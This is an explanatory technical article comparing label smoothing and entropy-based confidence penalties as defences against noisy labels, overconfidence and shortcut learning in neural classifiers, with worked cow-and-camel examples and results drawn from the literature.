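# Label smoothing and confidence penalties against noisy labels, compared with regularisation aimed at shortcuts

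## Wrong labels, overconfidence and shortcuts

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed set of classes. It learns from labelled examples, and some of the labels may be wrong. The model may also be more certain of its answers than its success rate justifies, or it may rely on a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in training but not under the conditions that matter later. These faults are easy to confuse because any of them can show up as a confident mistake. Label smoothing and the confidence penalty are small changes to the training objective that discourage very certain predictions, and researchers have proposed both as a defence against wrong labels. Regularisation against shortcuts instead changes which features the model relies on. In *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026)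 put label smoothing among the remedies for unreliable labels and keep a separate category for changes of conditions after training, though they add that both problems can occur at once.

### How cross-entropy produces certainty

Take 1,000 photographs, each of a cow or a camel. For each photograph a neural network computes one score per class, called a logit, which can be any number. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$ of the $K$ classes into probabilities that add up to one:

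$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If the cow logit is 2 higher than the camel logit, the network gives "cow" a probability of 88%, whatever the two numbers are. The network predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence.

A training label is usually a one-hot vector $y$, with a 1 for the given class and a 0 for every other class. The standard loss, cross-entropy, is $-\sum_k y_k \log p_k$, where $p_k$ is the probability the network assigns to class $k$. With a one-hot label, this reduces to $-\log p$ for the given class, which is zero only if that class gets a probability of exactly 1. Gradient descent trains the network by repeatedly making small changes to its weights in the direction that lowers the average loss.

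The derivative of this loss with respect to the logits is $p - y$. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) base their analysis of noisy labels on this term in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*. For the labelled class it equals $p - 1$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below 1, so gradient descent raises that logit. For every other class it equals $p$, so gradient descent lowers the logit. No finite logits yield a probability of exactly 1, so gradient descent never stops pushing the logits apart. When the cow logit leads by 2 on a photograph labelled "cow", the loss is 0.127. At a lead of 5 it is 0.0067, and at 10 about 0.00005. The prediction is "cow" in all three cases, and the later steps only make the network more confident. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) mention in a footnote to *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* that this loss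 keeps driving training examples away from the boundary between classes after the network has classified them correctly.

High confidence is a problem only when it exceeds accuracy, which is called overconfidence. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a model calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that of 100 predictions at 80% confidence, 80 are correct. They measure the mismatch with the expected calibration error. To calculate it, they sort predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in the bin. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, their 110-layer network had an average confidence well above its accuracy, while the two matched closely in an older 5-layer network. They suggested that the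 cause was the mechanism described above, in which more confidence still lowers the loss once a network classifies almost all training examples correctly. The overconfidence did not make the predictions less accurate. In one stretch of training, the loss on test data got worse while the test error fell from 29% to 27%.

Regularisation means changing training to improve results on new data rather than to lower the training loss. Weight decay, a common form, adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Wide gaps between logits generally require large weights, so the penalty counteracts training's tendency to keep widening those gaps. Guo and colleagues found that calibration kept improving as they increased weight decay, well past the setting that gave the best accuracy.

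One can also correct confidence after training with temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a single number chosen on held-out data. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) points out that this changes confidence but not accuracy, because the order of the logits stays the same. A method can therefore remove overconfidence without changing any predictions, so better calibration alone does not show that a model has coped with bad labels.

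### Random noise and systematic error

Label noise means wrong labels in the training data. It is random if the chance of an error depends at most on the true class and not on the particular photograph. A transition matrix $T$ then describes it fully: the entry $T_{ij}$ is the probability that an example of true class $i$ receives the label $j$. If one label in five flips between cow and camel,

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

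Noise is symmetric when all wrong classes are equally likely. With $K$ classes and an error rate $\rho$, each diagonal entry of $T$ is then $1-\rho$ and every other entry is $\rho/(K-1)$. Some experimenters draw the new label from all the classes, including the true one, so a nominal 20% noise rate on ten classes produces only 18% wrong labels. Noise can also be concentrated on classes that are easily confused. Li and Zhu (2024), in *Noisy Label Processing for Classification*, give the example of handwritten digits in which some 2s become 7s and some 3s become 8s. This noise is still random in the sense used here, provided a neat 2 is as likely to be mislabelled as a sloppy one. Anyone who knows $T$ can build it into the loss, a technique called loss correction. The loss for a given label $j$ becomes $-\log \sum_i T_{ij}\,p_i$, so the network's output $p$ can describe the true class while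 the product with $T$ accounts for the errors.

A systematic error depends on the input. An annotator who identifies animals by the ground they stand on calls every cow on sand a camel but never makes that mistake with a cow on grass. A single flip probability for cows cannot describe this pattern. Li and Zhu call such noise instance-dependent. They hold that class-level flips cannot reproduce realistic noise and remain the usual test because they are easy to generate.

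Real datasets can have many wrong labels. Li and Zhu report estimated label error rates of 8% for a set of ten easily confused animals, about 20% for the web-collected set WebVision and 38.5% for Clothing1M. The labels for Clothing1M's million training photographs came from keywords in the text around each photograph on shopping websites, so the errors seem unlikely to be random.

### Networks memorise wrong labels, usually late

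In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every training label in standard image sets with a random one, so that nothing in a picture could help predict its label. They then trained ordinary networks on these sets without retuning them. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, a small Inception network fitted 100% of the random labels. Its test accuracy was 9.78%, about what guessing gives. On ImageNet, which has nearly 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted the whole training set, and test error rose with the share of corrupted labels.

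Weight decay did not reliably prevent networks from fitting random labels. The ImageNet network still fitted 87.81% of them with weight decay on, although AlexNet failed to converge on random CIFAR-10 labels under the same condition. Ten years later, *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) treats the result as established and examines how a model can fit its training data perfectly and still predict well.

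Arpit and colleagues studied when networks memorise during training. They corrupted between 20% and 80% of the training data in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and tracked accuracy on clean validation data. With random labels, accuracy peaked before the networks had fitted the training set, then fell, because the networks learned the general pattern first and the noise afterwards. They also found regularisation more effective against memorisation than Zhang and colleagues had. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network at each training step, made networks fit random labels less well, with little loss of accuracy on real ones.

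Liu and colleagues explain this order with the term $p - y$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 labels in the cow example have flipped. At the start the network gives each class a probability of 0.5, so every label contributes a gradient of size 0.5. The 800 right labels push towards the true class with a total of 400, and the 200 wrong ones push against it with 100. Once the network gives the true class 0.8, a right label contributes only 0.2 and a wrong one 0.8, so each side totals 160. A network that recognised only the animal would stop improving there, at an average loss of about 0.50. To lower the loss further, it has to tell individual photographs apart and memorise which ones have flipped labels, which a large network has the capacity to do. Liu and colleagues proved that the same two phases occur in a simple linear classifier when the inputs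 have enough dimensions, so the effect does not depend on depth. According to the survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), the gradients of mislabelled examples also tend to cancel each other early in training, while those from patterns shared within a class add up.

The timing varies with the set-up. *Using Early-Learning Regularization to Classify Real-World Noisy Data* (2021) reports that a network trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% symmetric noise had memorised almost all the wrong labels by epoch 50 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) provide the most detailed recent measurements in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*. They trained a small network on MNIST for 200 epochs, with labels flipped uniformly to wrong classes, and repeated each condition with ten random seeds.

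| Wrong labels | Mislabelled digits given their true class at epoch 5 | Best test accuracy | Test accuracy at epoch 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96.3% | 97.3% | 85.5% |
| 40% | 95.7% | 96.5% | 65.9% |
| 60% | 93.8% | 94.8% | 43.0% |
| 80% | 82.8% | 86.3% | 20.0% |

By the end of training, the network had memorised between 96% and 98% of the wrong labels in every row. Its strong early performance with 80% of the labels wrong is less surprising given that the errors were spread over nine classes, at about 9% each, so the true class, at 20%, was still the most common label for any digit. Baygorrea and Gomes limit their conclusions to one architecture, two small datasets and artificial noise.

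They also ran a variant in which every wrong label was the next digit up. With 40% of the labels wrong in this way, the network gave 21% of the mislabelled digits their wrong label after a single epoch. It had hardly memorised anything by then, since the way it confused digits in general, mislabelled or not, would predict 19%. Instead, it had learned part of the error as a rule. Early learning favours any pattern in the labels, so it protects against wrong labels only when the errors have no pattern.

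Networks tend to fit right labels before wrong ones, and this tendency is well documented, but there is an exception even for random noise. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks to add numbers modulo 113, using the whole training set for every step instead of small batches. The networks fitted wrong labels slightly faster than right ones in the first epochs, and Liu and Lu saw the same order on MNIST. They attribute it to a larger training signal per wrong example under full-batch training. The networks also retained more of the addition rule than their answers reflected. After training with 80% wrong labels, filtering each neuron's weights down to their dominant frequency restored near-perfect test accuracy.

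### Cows on sand

Now suppose that 950 of the 1,000 photographs have the usual background, grass for cows and sand for camels, and the other 50 have the reverse. The model should classify by the animal's shape, and the background is a potential shortcut. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, gives the similar example of models that should separate waterbirds from landbirds but often rely on the water or land behind the bird. It defines a correlation as spurious if it ties the label to a feature that is irrelevant to the intended task, and uses the term "shortcut" when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. Which features are relevant depends on the task, so the background would be the right feature to use for classifying habitats.

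Three ways of labelling the same photographs give the following figures.

| Labels | Wrong labels | Shape matches label | Background matches label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 100% | 95% |
| 20% flipped at random | 200 | 80% | 77% |
| Labeller judges by background | 50 | 95% | 100% |

The 77% consists of 760 ordinary photographs whose labels were not flipped and 10 odd ones whose flipped label happens to fit the background. Random flips thus hurt both features almost equally. Shape's lead shrinks from five points to three, but shape remains the better predictor at any flip rate below one half. The labeller who goes by background makes only a quarter as many mistakes, but these make background the better predictor. Background predicts this labeller's labels perfectly, so minimising the training loss favours using it, and using the animal's shape as well would not lower the loss further.

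The number of errors is therefore a poor measure of the harm they do, and so is a transition matrix. If half the photographs with unusual backgrounds show cows and half show camels, the matrix for this labeller shows 5% flips in each direction, which looks like mild random noise. The matrix doesn't record that all the errors fall on these photographs, the only ones that could have taught the network to rely on shape rather than background.

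A network may not use shape even when shape predicts the labels better than background does. According to the survey of shortcuts, models tend to use a shortcut when the relevant feature is noisier than the spurious one, and also when the shortcut is easier to learn. Even with correct labels, a large network can sort 950 photographs by background and memorise the remaining 50. Random label flips make this slightly more likely because they reduce shape's advantage from 50 labels to 30. A rule based on background then disagrees with 230 labels and a rule based on shape with 200, compared with 50 and none before the flips.

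Overconfidence is independent of shortcut use. A network that classifies strictly by shape might get 900 of 1,000 new photographs right, because some are blurred, and still give every answer 99% confidence. It is overconfident by nine percentage points but uses no shortcut. A network can also use a shortcut without being overconfident overall. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) describes a search for confident mistakes in classifiers that had already undergone temperature scaling, which was meant to ensure that the mistakes were systematic rather than a by-product of poor calibration.

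A network that judges by background alone and gives every answer 95% confidence is right on 950 of the 1,000 photographs. It is perfectly calibrated but gets every cow on sand wrong. Lowering its confidence would worsen its calibration and correct none of the 50 mistakes. It would show overconfidence only if the animals' usual backgrounds changed. In a zoo where both animals stand on grass and sand equally often, it would be right half the time but still 95% confident.

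## Label smoothing

Label smoothing leaves the network and its inputs unchanged and alters only the target. A share ε of the target, called the smoothing rate, goes to a uniform distribution over all $K$ classes, and the rest stays with the given label. For a one-hot label $y$, the smoothed target is

$$q_k = (1-\varepsilon)\,y_k + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

The given class therefore receives $1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon/K$ and every other class $\varepsilon/K$. With ten classes and a rate of 0.1, these are 0.91 and 0.01. The loss is still cross-entropy, with $q$ in place of $y$. If $p_{\text{given}}$ is the probability of the given class, the loss separates into two parts:

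$$-\sum_k q_k \log p_k = -(1-\varepsilon)\log p_{\text{given}} - \frac{\varepsilon}{K}\sum_k \log p_k$$

The first part is the ordinary loss at slightly reduced weight. The second grows without limit as the predicted probability of any class approaches zero, so it heavily penalises ruling out a class completely.

### A target that finite logits can reach

The derivative of the loss with respect to the logits is now $p - q$. Training on a single example stops when the two are equal, and because every entry of $q$ is above zero, finite logits can get there. At that point the logit of the given class leads each of the others by

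$$\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon/K}{\varepsilon/K} = \ln\left(1+\frac{K(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

With ten classes and a smoothing rate of 0.1, the loss is lowest when the labelled class's logit exceeds each of the others by ln 91, or about 4.5. If the gap grows larger, gradient descent reduces it.

The cow-and-camel example has two classes, so a smoothing rate of 0.1 gives targets of 0.95 and 0.05, and the smoothed loss is lowest at a lead of ln 19, about 2.9. That loss is 0.227 at a lead of 2, 0.199 at the optimum, 0.257 at a lead of 5 and 0.500 at 10, whereas ordinary cross-entropy keeps falling as the lead grows.

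The best lead for the given class's logit also depends on the number of classes. With 1,000 classes and the same smoothing rate, it is 9.1, although the target for the given class is almost the same (0.9001 instead of 0.91). The remaining tenth is spread over far more classes, so each of their logits must be much further below that of the given class.

### What smoothing does to one wrong label

Suppose a photograph of a cow is mislabelled "camel", and the network correctly gives "camel" a probability of only 0.05. Under ordinary cross-entropy, the gradient on the camel logit is 0.05 − 1 = −0.95. Under smoothing at a rate of 0.1, it is 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.90. Training raises the camel logit in both cases, and smoothing reduces the initial gradient towards the wrong answer by only about 5%.

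Smoothing reduces the size of the gradient by 0.05 at every stage, so it matters more as the gradient gets smaller. When "camel" has reached a probability of 0.5, the gradient is −0.50 without smoothing and −0.45 with it. At 0.9, the two values are −0.10 and −0.05. At 0.95 the smoothed gradient is zero, and training on this photograph stops. By then the network has memorised the wrong label, and it predicts "camel" with 95% confidence instead of nearly 100%.

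Smoothing reduces the gradient from a correct label by the same 0.05, because the formula doesn't distinguish correct labels from wrong ones. Once the network gives the true class a probability of 0.95, a correct label produces no gradient, while a wrong label still pushes the network away from the true class with a gradient of 0.90. Smoothing does very little to the error from an individual wrong label, so any protection against wrong labels has to come from the way many examples combine in the network's shared weights.

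### Origin and effect on accuracy

Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015) introduced label smoothing in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*, a paper mostly about computationally efficient network designs. They argued that a network that learns to give full probability to every training label may fail to generalise. They also argued that a network with very large gaps between its logits adapts slowly, because no entry of the gradient can exceed 1 in size. Their intuition was that this happens because the model becomes too confident. Neither reason concerns wrong labels, although they also described the smoothed target as the distribution that results from replacing the training label with a random draw with probability ε.

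In a test on ImageNet, label smoothing with a rate of 0.1 lowered the top-1 error, the share of images for which the highest-ranked class is wrong, from 23.1% to 22.8%. The top-5 error, which counts an image as wrong only if the true class is not among the five highest-ranked, fell from 6.3% to 6.1%. In the same series of changes, splitting the network's first large filter into smaller ones lowered the top-1 error by a further 1.2 points, four times as much as label smoothing did.

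Later gains vary a good deal. In *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017) tried a range of smoothing rates on image, language and speech tasks, and 0.1 worked best on most of them. On the speech corpus TIMIT, the phoneme error rate fell from 23.2% to 21.6%. Their translation system gained about 1.2 points of BLEU, a score for overlap with human translations, when trained without dropout, but only 0.1 with dropout.

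Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) report a similar spread of gains on ImageNet in *MaxSup*. Smoothing raised the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, from 76.4% to 76.9%. It raised the accuracy of DeiT-Small, a small transformer, from 74.4% to 76.1%, but the researchers had switched off two forms of data augmentation that normally regularise such models. Together with the translation result, this suggests that smoothing helps most when little else limits overfitting.

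Label smoothing can leave every predicted class unchanged. Hanselle and colleagues analysed a linear model fitted by least squares to labels of +1 and −1. In this model, smoothing multiplies the whole solution by 1 − ε, so every output shrinks by the same factor and keeps its sign. Any gain in accuracy must depend on something this model lacks, such as a different loss or several layers of learned features.

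### Calibration

Label smoothing affects confidence much more consistently. In *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) measured the expected calibration error of three networks with ordinary training, with ordinary training followed by temperature scaling, and with label smoothing.

| Task and network | Ordinary training | With temperature scaling | With label smoothing |
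|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | 0.150 | 0.021 | 0.024 (ε = 0.05) |
| ImageNet, Inception-v4 | 0.071 | 0.022 | 0.035 (ε = 0.1) |
| English–German translation, Transformer | 0.056 | 0.018 | 0.019 (ε = 0.1) |

In Müller and colleagues' experiments, label smoothing removed between half and five-sixths of the calibration error. Temperature scaling did slightly better each time, though they had not tuned the smoothing rate extensively for ImageNet. Smoothing hardly changed accuracy, and the Inception-v4 network scored 80.9% with and without it.

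A translation system builds a sentence by extending several promising candidates at once and comparing their probabilities, so a change in confidence can change the output. Müller and colleagues found that a network trained with label smoothing translated better, as measured by BLEU, than an ordinary network with temperature scaling, whatever the temperature. However, the smoothed network gave the correct next word a lower probability on average than the ordinary one did, again at any temperature. Better calibration explained only part of the improvement in BLEU.

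Researchers have recently returned to smoothing to address poor calibration in language models, which are classifiers whose classes are the tokens (words and pieces of words) in their vocabulary. Developers usually fine-tune these models on example instructions and responses before release. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, found that this instruction tuning made a range of open models considerably worse calibrated. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports that on GlobalMMLU, a test of knowledge in many languages, tuned models were more overconfident than their base versions in every language tested, including languages unlikely to appear in the tuning data.

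Both papers propose label smoothing during fine-tuning as a remedy. Huang and colleagues conclude that it can keep a model calibrated throughout the tuning, but that in some settings it does very little. They attribute the difference to how overconfident a model can become, which depends on the sizes of its hidden layers and vocabulary. The formula for the best lead makes the role of vocabulary plausible. With 30,000 tokens and a rate of 0.1, smoothing penalises the given token's lead over the other logits only once it exceeds 12.5, compared with 4.5 for ten classes. Smoothing therefore does little to restrain a model that never reaches such a lead. The smoothed loss also involves the probability of every token in the vocabulary, so Huang and colleagues wrote a custom routine to keep memory use down.

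### Tighter clusters and what they lose

Smoothing also changes what the network computes before it reaches the logits. The penultimate layer turns each image into a vector $x$, and the last layer compares this vector with one template $w_k$ per class. The logit is the product $x^\top w_k$, which is related to the distance between the two:

$$\|x-w_k\|^2 = x^\top x - 2x^\top w_k + w_k^\top w_k$$

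The first term is the same for all classes, and the last is usually about the same, so a higher logit means a shorter distance and equal logits mean equal distances. The smoothed target gives every wrong class the same probability, so at the optimum all the wrong logits are equal. The network therefore has to place each training image close to the template of its own class and equally far from all the others. With one-hot labels, the logit of the given class only has to be far above the rest, and the wrong logits can differ from one another by any amount.

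Müller and colleagues showed this by projecting the network's representations of images from three classes onto the plane through those classes' templates. Each class formed a broad cloud without smoothing, but a tight cluster at one corner of a regular triangle with it. The clearest example used two breeds of poodle and a fish, the tench. The ordinary network's representation of a particular poodle in effect showed how much it resembled a tench, and smoothing removed almost all of that information.

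This loss of information matters for knowledge distillation, in which a small "student" network learns from the output probabilities of a larger "teacher". The probabilities of wrong classes are useful to the student. Pereyra and colleagues give the example of a picture of a BMW, for which a good network assigns "Audi" a much higher probability than "carrot". A one-hot label doesn't include this information. Developers often raise the temperature of the teacher's outputs during distillation to give these small differences more weight.

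In one experiment on MNIST digits, Müller and colleagues trained a teacher with dropout that had a test error of 0.67%, and its student reached 0.74%. When they trained the teacher with smoothing instead of dropout, its error fell to 0.59%, but its student's error rose to 0.91%. They repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-56 as teacher and the older AlexNet as student. Smoothing improved the teacher at rates up to 0.6, but its students did no better than students trained directly on smoothed labels without a teacher, and sometimes did worse.

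To measure the loss of information, Müller and colleagues took 600 training images from two classes and estimated how much information the difference between the two logits contained about which image the network had seen. In the smoothed network, the estimate rose early in training and then fell to slightly above one bit, which is just enough to tell the two classes apart. Smoothing does not always harm distillation, however. Zhou and colleagues cite work from 2022 in which teachers trained with smoothing notably improved distillation at a low temperature. Müller and colleagues left the question open for translation, because the teacher gets about a fifth of its training tokens wrong and a student might copy those mistakes.

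Features that have lost such detail are also less useful for new tasks. Zhou and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, froze it, and fitted only a new final layer to CIFAR-10. Features from ordinary training gave 81.4% accuracy and features from smoothed training gave 74.6%, even though the smoothed network did better on ImageNet. Smoothing reduced a measure of variation within each class from 0.331 to 0.254 on validation images.

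Compact classes can be an advantage, though, when a network has to recognise images that belong to none of its classes, because they leave more empty space for those images. Bahavan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SmoothOperator*, study this task, called open-set recognition, and describe smoothing as one of the reasons for recent progress on it. Their losses compare feature vectors on a sphere. One term pulls each image towards its own class and another spreads images apart, and only the first uses the labels. Smoothing therefore weakens that pull, which seems to be the opposite of what Müller and colleagues saw with a different loss.

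Bahavan and colleagues adjust the smoothing rate for each image. An image whose class stands out gets strong smoothing, while one close to a competing class gets weak smoothing, so that training pushes the network harder to predict its label. The method improved the networks' accuracy and their ability to reject unknown images by up to 4.7%. However, it could easily reinforce wrong labels. A cow labelled "camel" should look like an image close to a competing class, so the method would push the network harder to predict "camel".

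### When the network disagrees with the label

Zhou and colleagues trace several of these side effects to one term. Subtracting the ordinary loss from the smoothed one leaves

$$\varepsilon\left(z_{\text{given}} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k z_k\right)$$

Label smoothing is thus cross-entropy plus a penalty on the difference between the given class's logit and the average logit. When the network predicts the given class, the penalty restrains its confidence. When it predicts another class, the penalty still lowers the given class's logit but does not lower the logit of the wrongly predicted class. Zhou and colleagues call this second effect "error amplification" and say it causes overconfident mistakes.

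The name overstates what happens in a single training step. The full gradient is still $p - q$, so training raises the given class's logit as long as the network assigns that class less probability than its target. Smoothing weakens this correction by 0.05, the same amount by which it weakened the pull of the wrong "camel" label, but does not reverse it. The weaker correction helps when the label is wrong and the network is right.

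The experimental evidence for this term is also less clear than it looks. Zhou and colleagues trained DeiT-Small on ImageNet with each part of the smoothing penalty separately. Ordinary training reached 74.21%, full smoothing 75.91%, the restraining part alone 75.98%, and the error-amplifying part alone 73.63%. The last figure may not show how much harm the error-amplifying part does within ordinary smoothing, because they changed its weighting for this test. Ordinary smoothing weights the gap to each higher logit by ε/1000. The test divided by the number of higher logits instead of 1000, so when only a few were higher, each gap counted for hundreds of times as much. Removing the error-amplifying part from ordinary smoothing gained 0.07 points, which is less than the variation between runs of the same model in their other results.

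Their own method, MaxSup, applies the penalty to the highest logit, whether or not it belongs to the given class. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 76.9% with label smoothing to 77.7% with MaxSup, and its transfer accuracy on CIFAR-10 recovered to 81.0%, almost the level reached with ordinary training.

### Abstaining when unsure

Label smoothing does the clearest damage when someone uses the network's confidence to decide which answers to trust. In selective classification, the network answers only if its confidence exceeds a threshold and otherwise abstains, for instance by passing a scan to a doctor. The share of inputs it answers is its coverage, and the error rate among those answers is its risk. Only the ranking of answers by confidence matters for this purpose. A network that gives every answer 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is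 useless for choosing which answers to reject.

An ordinary network does this rather well. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) found with *probly*, a software package and benchmark, that a plain ResNet-50 was highly competitive on ImageNet with methods designed to estimate uncertainty. In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) examined how smoothing affects this ability. They trained a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on ImageNet, and a third network to label every pixel of Cityscapes street scenes. They changed only the smoothing rate between runs of the same network.

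Label smoothing slightly reduced the error when the networks had to classify nearly every input. As the networks were allowed to reject more inputs, the smoothed ones soon did worse than the ordinary ones, and a higher smoothing rate widened the gap. When Xia and colleagues allowed only 1% error on ImageNet, the smoothed networks could classify almost none of the images. On one street scene, the ordinary and the smoothed network both mistook part of the pavement for road, but the ordinary one did so with low confidence and the smoothed one with extremely high confidence.

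They then mixed 40,000 ImageNet photographs with about 51,000 sketches of the same classes, expecting the networks to do worse on the sketches. They kept only the most confident tenth of each network's answers, or 9,088 per network.

| Smoothing rate | Wrong answers, photographs | Wrong answers, sketches | Error rate among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 74 | 1.8% |
| 0.1 | 174 | 296 | 5.2% |
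| 0.2 | 225 | 549 | 8.5% |
| 0.3 | 258 | 647 | 10.0% |

With label smoothing at the usual rate of 0.1, the most confident answers contained nearly three times as many mistakes, and most of the additional mistakes were on sketches. Smoothing lowered the error rate over the whole mixed set, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

Xia and colleagues explain it with the difference between the smoothed and the ordinary gradient. For the highest logit, on average over the possible labels, that difference is

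$$\varepsilon\,(1-P_{\text{error}}) - \frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

where $P_{\text{error}}$ is the probability that the prediction is wrong. With ten classes and a rate of 0.1, smoothing presses down on the top logit with 0.08 if the prediction has a 90% chance of being right, but with only 0.04 if the chance is 50%. It lowers the confidence of good answers more than that of doubtful ones. If the network fitted its smoothed targets perfectly everywhere, the ranking would survive, because smoothing the true probabilities keeps their order. Real networks fit some inputs much better than others, and among answers with similar confidence the poorly fitted ones get less suppression.

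This is compatible with the better calibration Müller and colleagues measured, because smoothing can bring average confidence closer to average accuracy while making confidence a less reliable way to rank right answers above wrong ones.

The damage is largely reversible without retraining. In a smoothed network, wrong answers tend to have a higher top logit than right answers with the same softmax confidence, so the logits still contain information that the softmax discards. Xia and colleagues subtracted the average logit, divided by the norm of the logit vector, and used the largest resulting value as the confidence. This restored most of what the smoothed networks had lost and made little difference to ordinary ones, whose right and wrong answers had similar top logits at the same confidence. Xia and colleagues note that smoothing is so common in ImageNet training that papers often do not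 mention it. Many public models with high accuracy and poor selective classification turned out to have used it, so the method is relevant to many networks already in use.

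## The confidence penalty

Label smoothing limits confidence by changing the target. The confidence penalty keeps the one-hot label and instead adds a term to the loss that depends on how certain the network's output is. The measure of certainty is entropy,

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

which is highest when all classes have the same probability and zero when one class has all of it. For the cow-and-camel network it is 0.693 when both classes have 50%, 0.325 when one has 90% and 0.056 when one has 99%. The loss becomes

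$$L = -\log p_{\text{given}} - \beta H(p)$$

where the developer chooses the positive weight β. The loss falls as entropy rises, so training favours less certain outputs. The added term contains no label, which means it penalises confidence in the predicted class whether or not that class matches the label.

### Origin in reinforcement learning

The idea comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. The model gives each possible action a probability. If an early success pushes one close to 1, the model stops trying the alternatives and may never find a better one. A bonus for high entropy keeps it exploring. Pereyra and colleagues credit this use to Williams and Peng in 1991. They also cite Miller and colleagues, who in 1996 used an entropy term with classifiers to avoid poor starting points. The benefit shrank quickly in networks with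 more than eight hidden units.

Pereyra and colleagues applied the penalty to large networks in supervised learning, where it has a different purpose. A classifier should converge quickly at first and needs restraint only later, when it starts to overfit. They therefore proposed two variants. One, annealing, increases β as training proceeds. The other applies the penalty only when entropy drops below a threshold Γ:

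$$L = -\log p_{\text{given}} + \beta \max(0,\ \Gamma - H(p))$$

With the threshold Γ at 0.2, the cow-and-camel network could reach about 95% confidence before the penalty applied. In early trials the threshold sped up convergence but added a setting to tune. Most experiments gave comparable results without it, so the paper concentrates on the simple version.

### Label smoothing in reverse

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is defined as $\mathrm{KL}(a\|b) = \sum_k a_k \log (a_k/b_k)$, is zero only if the two are identical, and generally changes if they swap places. With $u$ as the uniform distribution over $K$ classes,

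$$\mathrm{KL}(u\|p) = -\log K - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \log p_k \qquad\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\|u) = \log K - H(p)$$

The sum in the left-hand expression is the one in the smoothed loss. Dividing the smoothed loss by 1 − ε and dropping constants gives

$$L_{\text{smoothing}} = -\log p_{\text{given}} + \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{KL}(u\|p) \qquad\qquad L_{\text{penalty}} = -\log p_{\text{given}} + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\|u)$$

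Both methods therefore pull the output towards the uniform distribution, but they differ in the direction of the divergence. Pereyra and colleagues pointed out this connection, but their formula for smoothing has a minus sign before the divergence. The sign must be wrong, because the loss would fall without limit as the probability of any wrong class approached zero. Their formula for the threshold variant has the same error. Meister, Salesky and Cotterell (2020), in *Generalized Entropy Regularization*, call the earlier notation imprecise and use a plus sign for both divergences.

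The direction matters most at high confidence. These are the two divergences for two classes:

| Confidence | KL(u‖p), as in smoothing | KL(p‖u), as in the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.511 | 0.368 |
| 99% | 1.614 | 0.637 |
| 99.99% | 3.912 | 0.692 |

The confidence penalty weights each class by its predicted probability, so a class with almost no probability contributes almost nothing. The penalty cannot exceed log K for K classes, or 0.693 for two. The network can therefore rule out a class with little increase in its loss. The label smoothing term, by contrast, weights all classes equally and has no upper limit.

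The difference also affects how the network ranks wrong classes. In the BMW example from Pereyra and colleagues, "Audi" has a probability of 10⁻³ and "carrot" 10⁻⁹. With 1,000 classes and a smoothing rate of 0.1, label smoothing sets a target of 10⁻⁴ for every wrong class, so it raises the carrot logit with a gradient of about 10⁻⁴. With the penalty at β = 0.1, the gradient is about 10⁻⁹. If the same holds for most unlikely classes, the penalty should erase less of the information about which classes resemble each other.

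### How strong a given β is

Pereyra and colleagues give the gradient of the entropy with respect to a logit:

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_i} = p_i\,(-\log p_i - H)$$

Now take two classes, and let $p$ be the probability of the given class and $\ell = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ its lead over the other logit. Subtracting β times this gradient from the ordinary one, $p-1$, gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_{\text{given}}} = -(1-p)\,(1-\beta p\,\ell)$$

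This is zero when $\ell = 1/(\beta p)$. With β = 0.1, the best lead is about 10, which corresponds to a confidence of 99.995%. With label smoothing at a rate of 0.1, the best lead is 2.94, which corresponds to a confidence of 95%. The penalty gives the same 95% confidence when β is about 0.36, and 78% when β = 1.

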